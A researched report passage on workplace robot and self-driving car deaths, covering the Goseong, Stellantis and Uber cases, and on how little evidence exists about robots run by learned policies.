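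South Korean authorities responded differently to two other machinery deaths. *Detention sought for SPC Samlip officials over worker’s death* (Choi, 2026) reports that police sought to detain four officials at a bakery where a woman died while greasing a conveyor by hand. The automatic lubricator had broken down, so the company had good reason to know that workers were reaching into the machine. Prosecutors dropped the case against the chief executive of Maeil Dairies over a conveyor death, which they attributed to worker negligence in an "exceptional incident", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges*.

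### The man reported as mistaken for a box

Another widely reported robot death happened in Goseong in November 2023. A robotics company's employee in his forties was checking a sensor on a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a vegetable distribution centre. The robot's arm grabbed him and pressed him against the conveyor, and he died of injuries to his face and chest. Early reports said the robot had failed to tell him from a box, and many people took this as a failure of AI.

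A police investigator told the Associated Press soon afterwards that this was wrong. He said the robot was not an advanced AI machine and simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. Early evidence pointed more towards human error than a fault in the robot.

The difference affects what anyone should have foreseen. It is surprising when a network misclassifies a person as a box, but a simple machine that grabs whatever sets off its sensor is working as designed. Anyone who works on that sensor with the power on is in obvious danger. OSHA's robot guidance already warned in the 1980s that many accidents happen during testing, repair and adjustment.

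Police said they would investigate the site's safety managers for possible negligence. The outcome doesn't seem to have been widely reported, so it is unclear whether a court held anyone responsible.

### Stellantis in Dundee, Michigan

Ronald Adams Sr., a 63-year-old machine repairman, died on 7 April 2025 while working on an industrial washer at the Stellantis engine plant in Dundee. The machine that killed him carried engine parts to and from the washer, but sources describe it differently. ISS Source's *MI Engine Worker Crushed by Mechanical Arm* (2025) attributes the term "mechanical arm" to company officials, while White's *One year since the death of Stellantis worker Ronald Adams Sr* (2026) describes an overhead gantry crane. White writes for the World Socialist Web Site, a campaigning outlet strongly hostile to both Stellantis and the car workers' union.

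The Detroit News obtained court papers from a lawsuit by Adams's widow, and the Serbian article *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, in Novosti, summarises the newspaper's report. The medical examiner found that Adams died of crushing injuries and asphyxia. Most claims about the cause of the accident remain allegations.

| Claim | Who makes it | Response or status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used a special key to bypass the washer's safety mechanism, so Adams could work on it while the arm was still live | The widow's lawsuit | Her lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key |
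| The area lacked proper guards and safe procedures | The widow's lawsuit | The washer's supplier, Fives Cinetic, says safe procedures at Stellantis would have prevented the accident |
| The system moved while in a test mode two days earlier | A worker's report in the court papers | No public finding on whether it contributed |
| Managers let such keys circulate in the plant | Workers at a hearing that White's allies organised | No official finding |

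ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail*, a secondary account, also reports that the plant's lawyers said the accident would not have happened if nobody had deliberately defeated the safety measures. Even if that is right, it does not establish who defeated them or whether managers knew.

The judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, so the case can continue, but that decision does not establish that Stellantis was at fault. In Michigan, an employee's family can generally sue the employer only for an intentional wrong. One way to prove this is to show that the employer knew an injury was certain and disregarded it. This may be why the bypass key and the earlier fault report matter so much to the claim.

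Michigan's workplace safety agency, MIOSHA, had published no findings a year after the death. It told White that investigators sometimes need further legal or administrative steps to obtain information. That statement doesn't establish White's inference that Stellantis or the union was obstructing the agency. In late July 2026, the World Socialist Web Site described the agency as "still silent" in the headline of *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026).

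None of these accounts mentions learned control, and White says contractors from Fives Cinetic programmed the washer and gantry. Whatever made the machine move, the lockout rule exists to prevent unexpected start-up during repair. If the court papers are accurate, someone had also reported unexpected movement two days earlier, which would make it harder for the plant to call the danger unforeseeable.

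Regulators can hold an employer responsible even when the worker reached into the machine. After a conveyor killed Antonio Gaston at a Stellantis plant in Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, OSHA found that he had reached over it, according to ATV's *Robot ubio radnika u kompaniji*. The agency still cited Stellantis for a serious violation over missing guards and proposed a fine of about $16,000. Stellantis appealed, White reports.

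### Uber in Tempe, Arizona

The best-documented death involving a perception system trained on data is that of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, published its report in 2019. The table shows how the software classified her as the car approached. The distances are calculated from the car's speed of about 43 mph, or 19 metres a second.

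| Time before impact | Approximate distance | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 81 to 52 m | Vehicle or other object, switching repeatedly | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 s | 29 m | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
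| 1.2 s | 23 m | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which settles much of the uncertainty Rane left about the cause. Roughly three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections, so the situation was foreseeable.

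Several human decisions then allowed the classifier's errors to cause a fatal crash. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to reduce false alarms, and had capped braking at 7 metres per second squared. At that rate the car needed about 26 m to stop, so it could have stopped in time if it had braked 50 m away, but not 23 m away. When the delay ended, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision, sounded an alert and began only a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

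Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This is fairly strong support for keeping a separate protective system, though the results deserve some caution because Volvo was testing its own system.

The safety board found that the probable cause was test driver Rafaela Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's limited oversight of testing. The board's findings don't decide legal liability.

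A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family within days. Vasquez, whose job was to catch the software's mistakes, was the only person convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A shift supervisor told to watch a robot arm controlled by a trained model could end up in the same position, especially if the operator relies on that supervisor instead of a scanner.

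### No confirmed injury by a learned industrial robot

As of early October 2026, no public investigation appears to have confirmed that a learned policy caused an injury in a factory or warehouse. The nearest case is an allegation in a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, filed against the company in November 2025. He claimed that Figure had dismissed him for raising safety concerns, and that a malfunctioning Figure robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Nobody was reported hurt, and it isn't clear from the lawsuit's description whether a learned policy caused the movement.

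The absence of confirmed injuries is weak evidence of safety, because few learned robots are in use. Larry Layne, of the US occupational safety institute NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related deaths at US workplaces from 1992 to 2017. If an average of roughly 150,000 robots were in use during that period, that is about one death per 100,000 robots a year. If 10,000 robots had run under learned control for two years, which is a guess, one would expect 0.2 deaths at the same rate, with an 82% chance of none. Even if learned robots were five times as deadly, the chance of none would still be 37%. It would take about 300,000 robot-years without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than the average robot in Layne's period.

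Deaths are the most visible outcome, but robots trained on data may already have bruised hands or knocked people over without anyone publishing it. Companies have little reason to announce near misses, and a regulator's findings can take well over a year to appear, as at Dundee.

A learned policy could also contribute to an accident that is officially attributed entirely to something else. If an arm hits someone in an unguarded area, an inspector can establish a violation from the missing guard alone, without asking why the arm moved. That is sensible enforcement, but it leaves no information about how the policy behaved. Press reports can make the opposite error and blame a recognition failure that could not have happened. In Goseong, the accident was reported as "robot mistakes man for box", but the machine had no ability to distinguish between objects.

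The factory cases are good evidence about surrounding events such as restarts, repairs with the power on and people reaching past guards. These have injured workers for decades, and operators already have duties that address them. The cases can't show how often a robot running a learned policy would swing towards someone in normal operation, or whether it would do so in ways that existing safeguards miss.

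The US road safety regulator collects better evidence than OSHA on whether automation was involved in an accident. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, including whether the system was engaged around the time of the crash. OSHA requires employers to report deaths within 8 hours, and amputations and hospital admissions within 24 hours, but does not require them to say whether a learned model was moving the machine.
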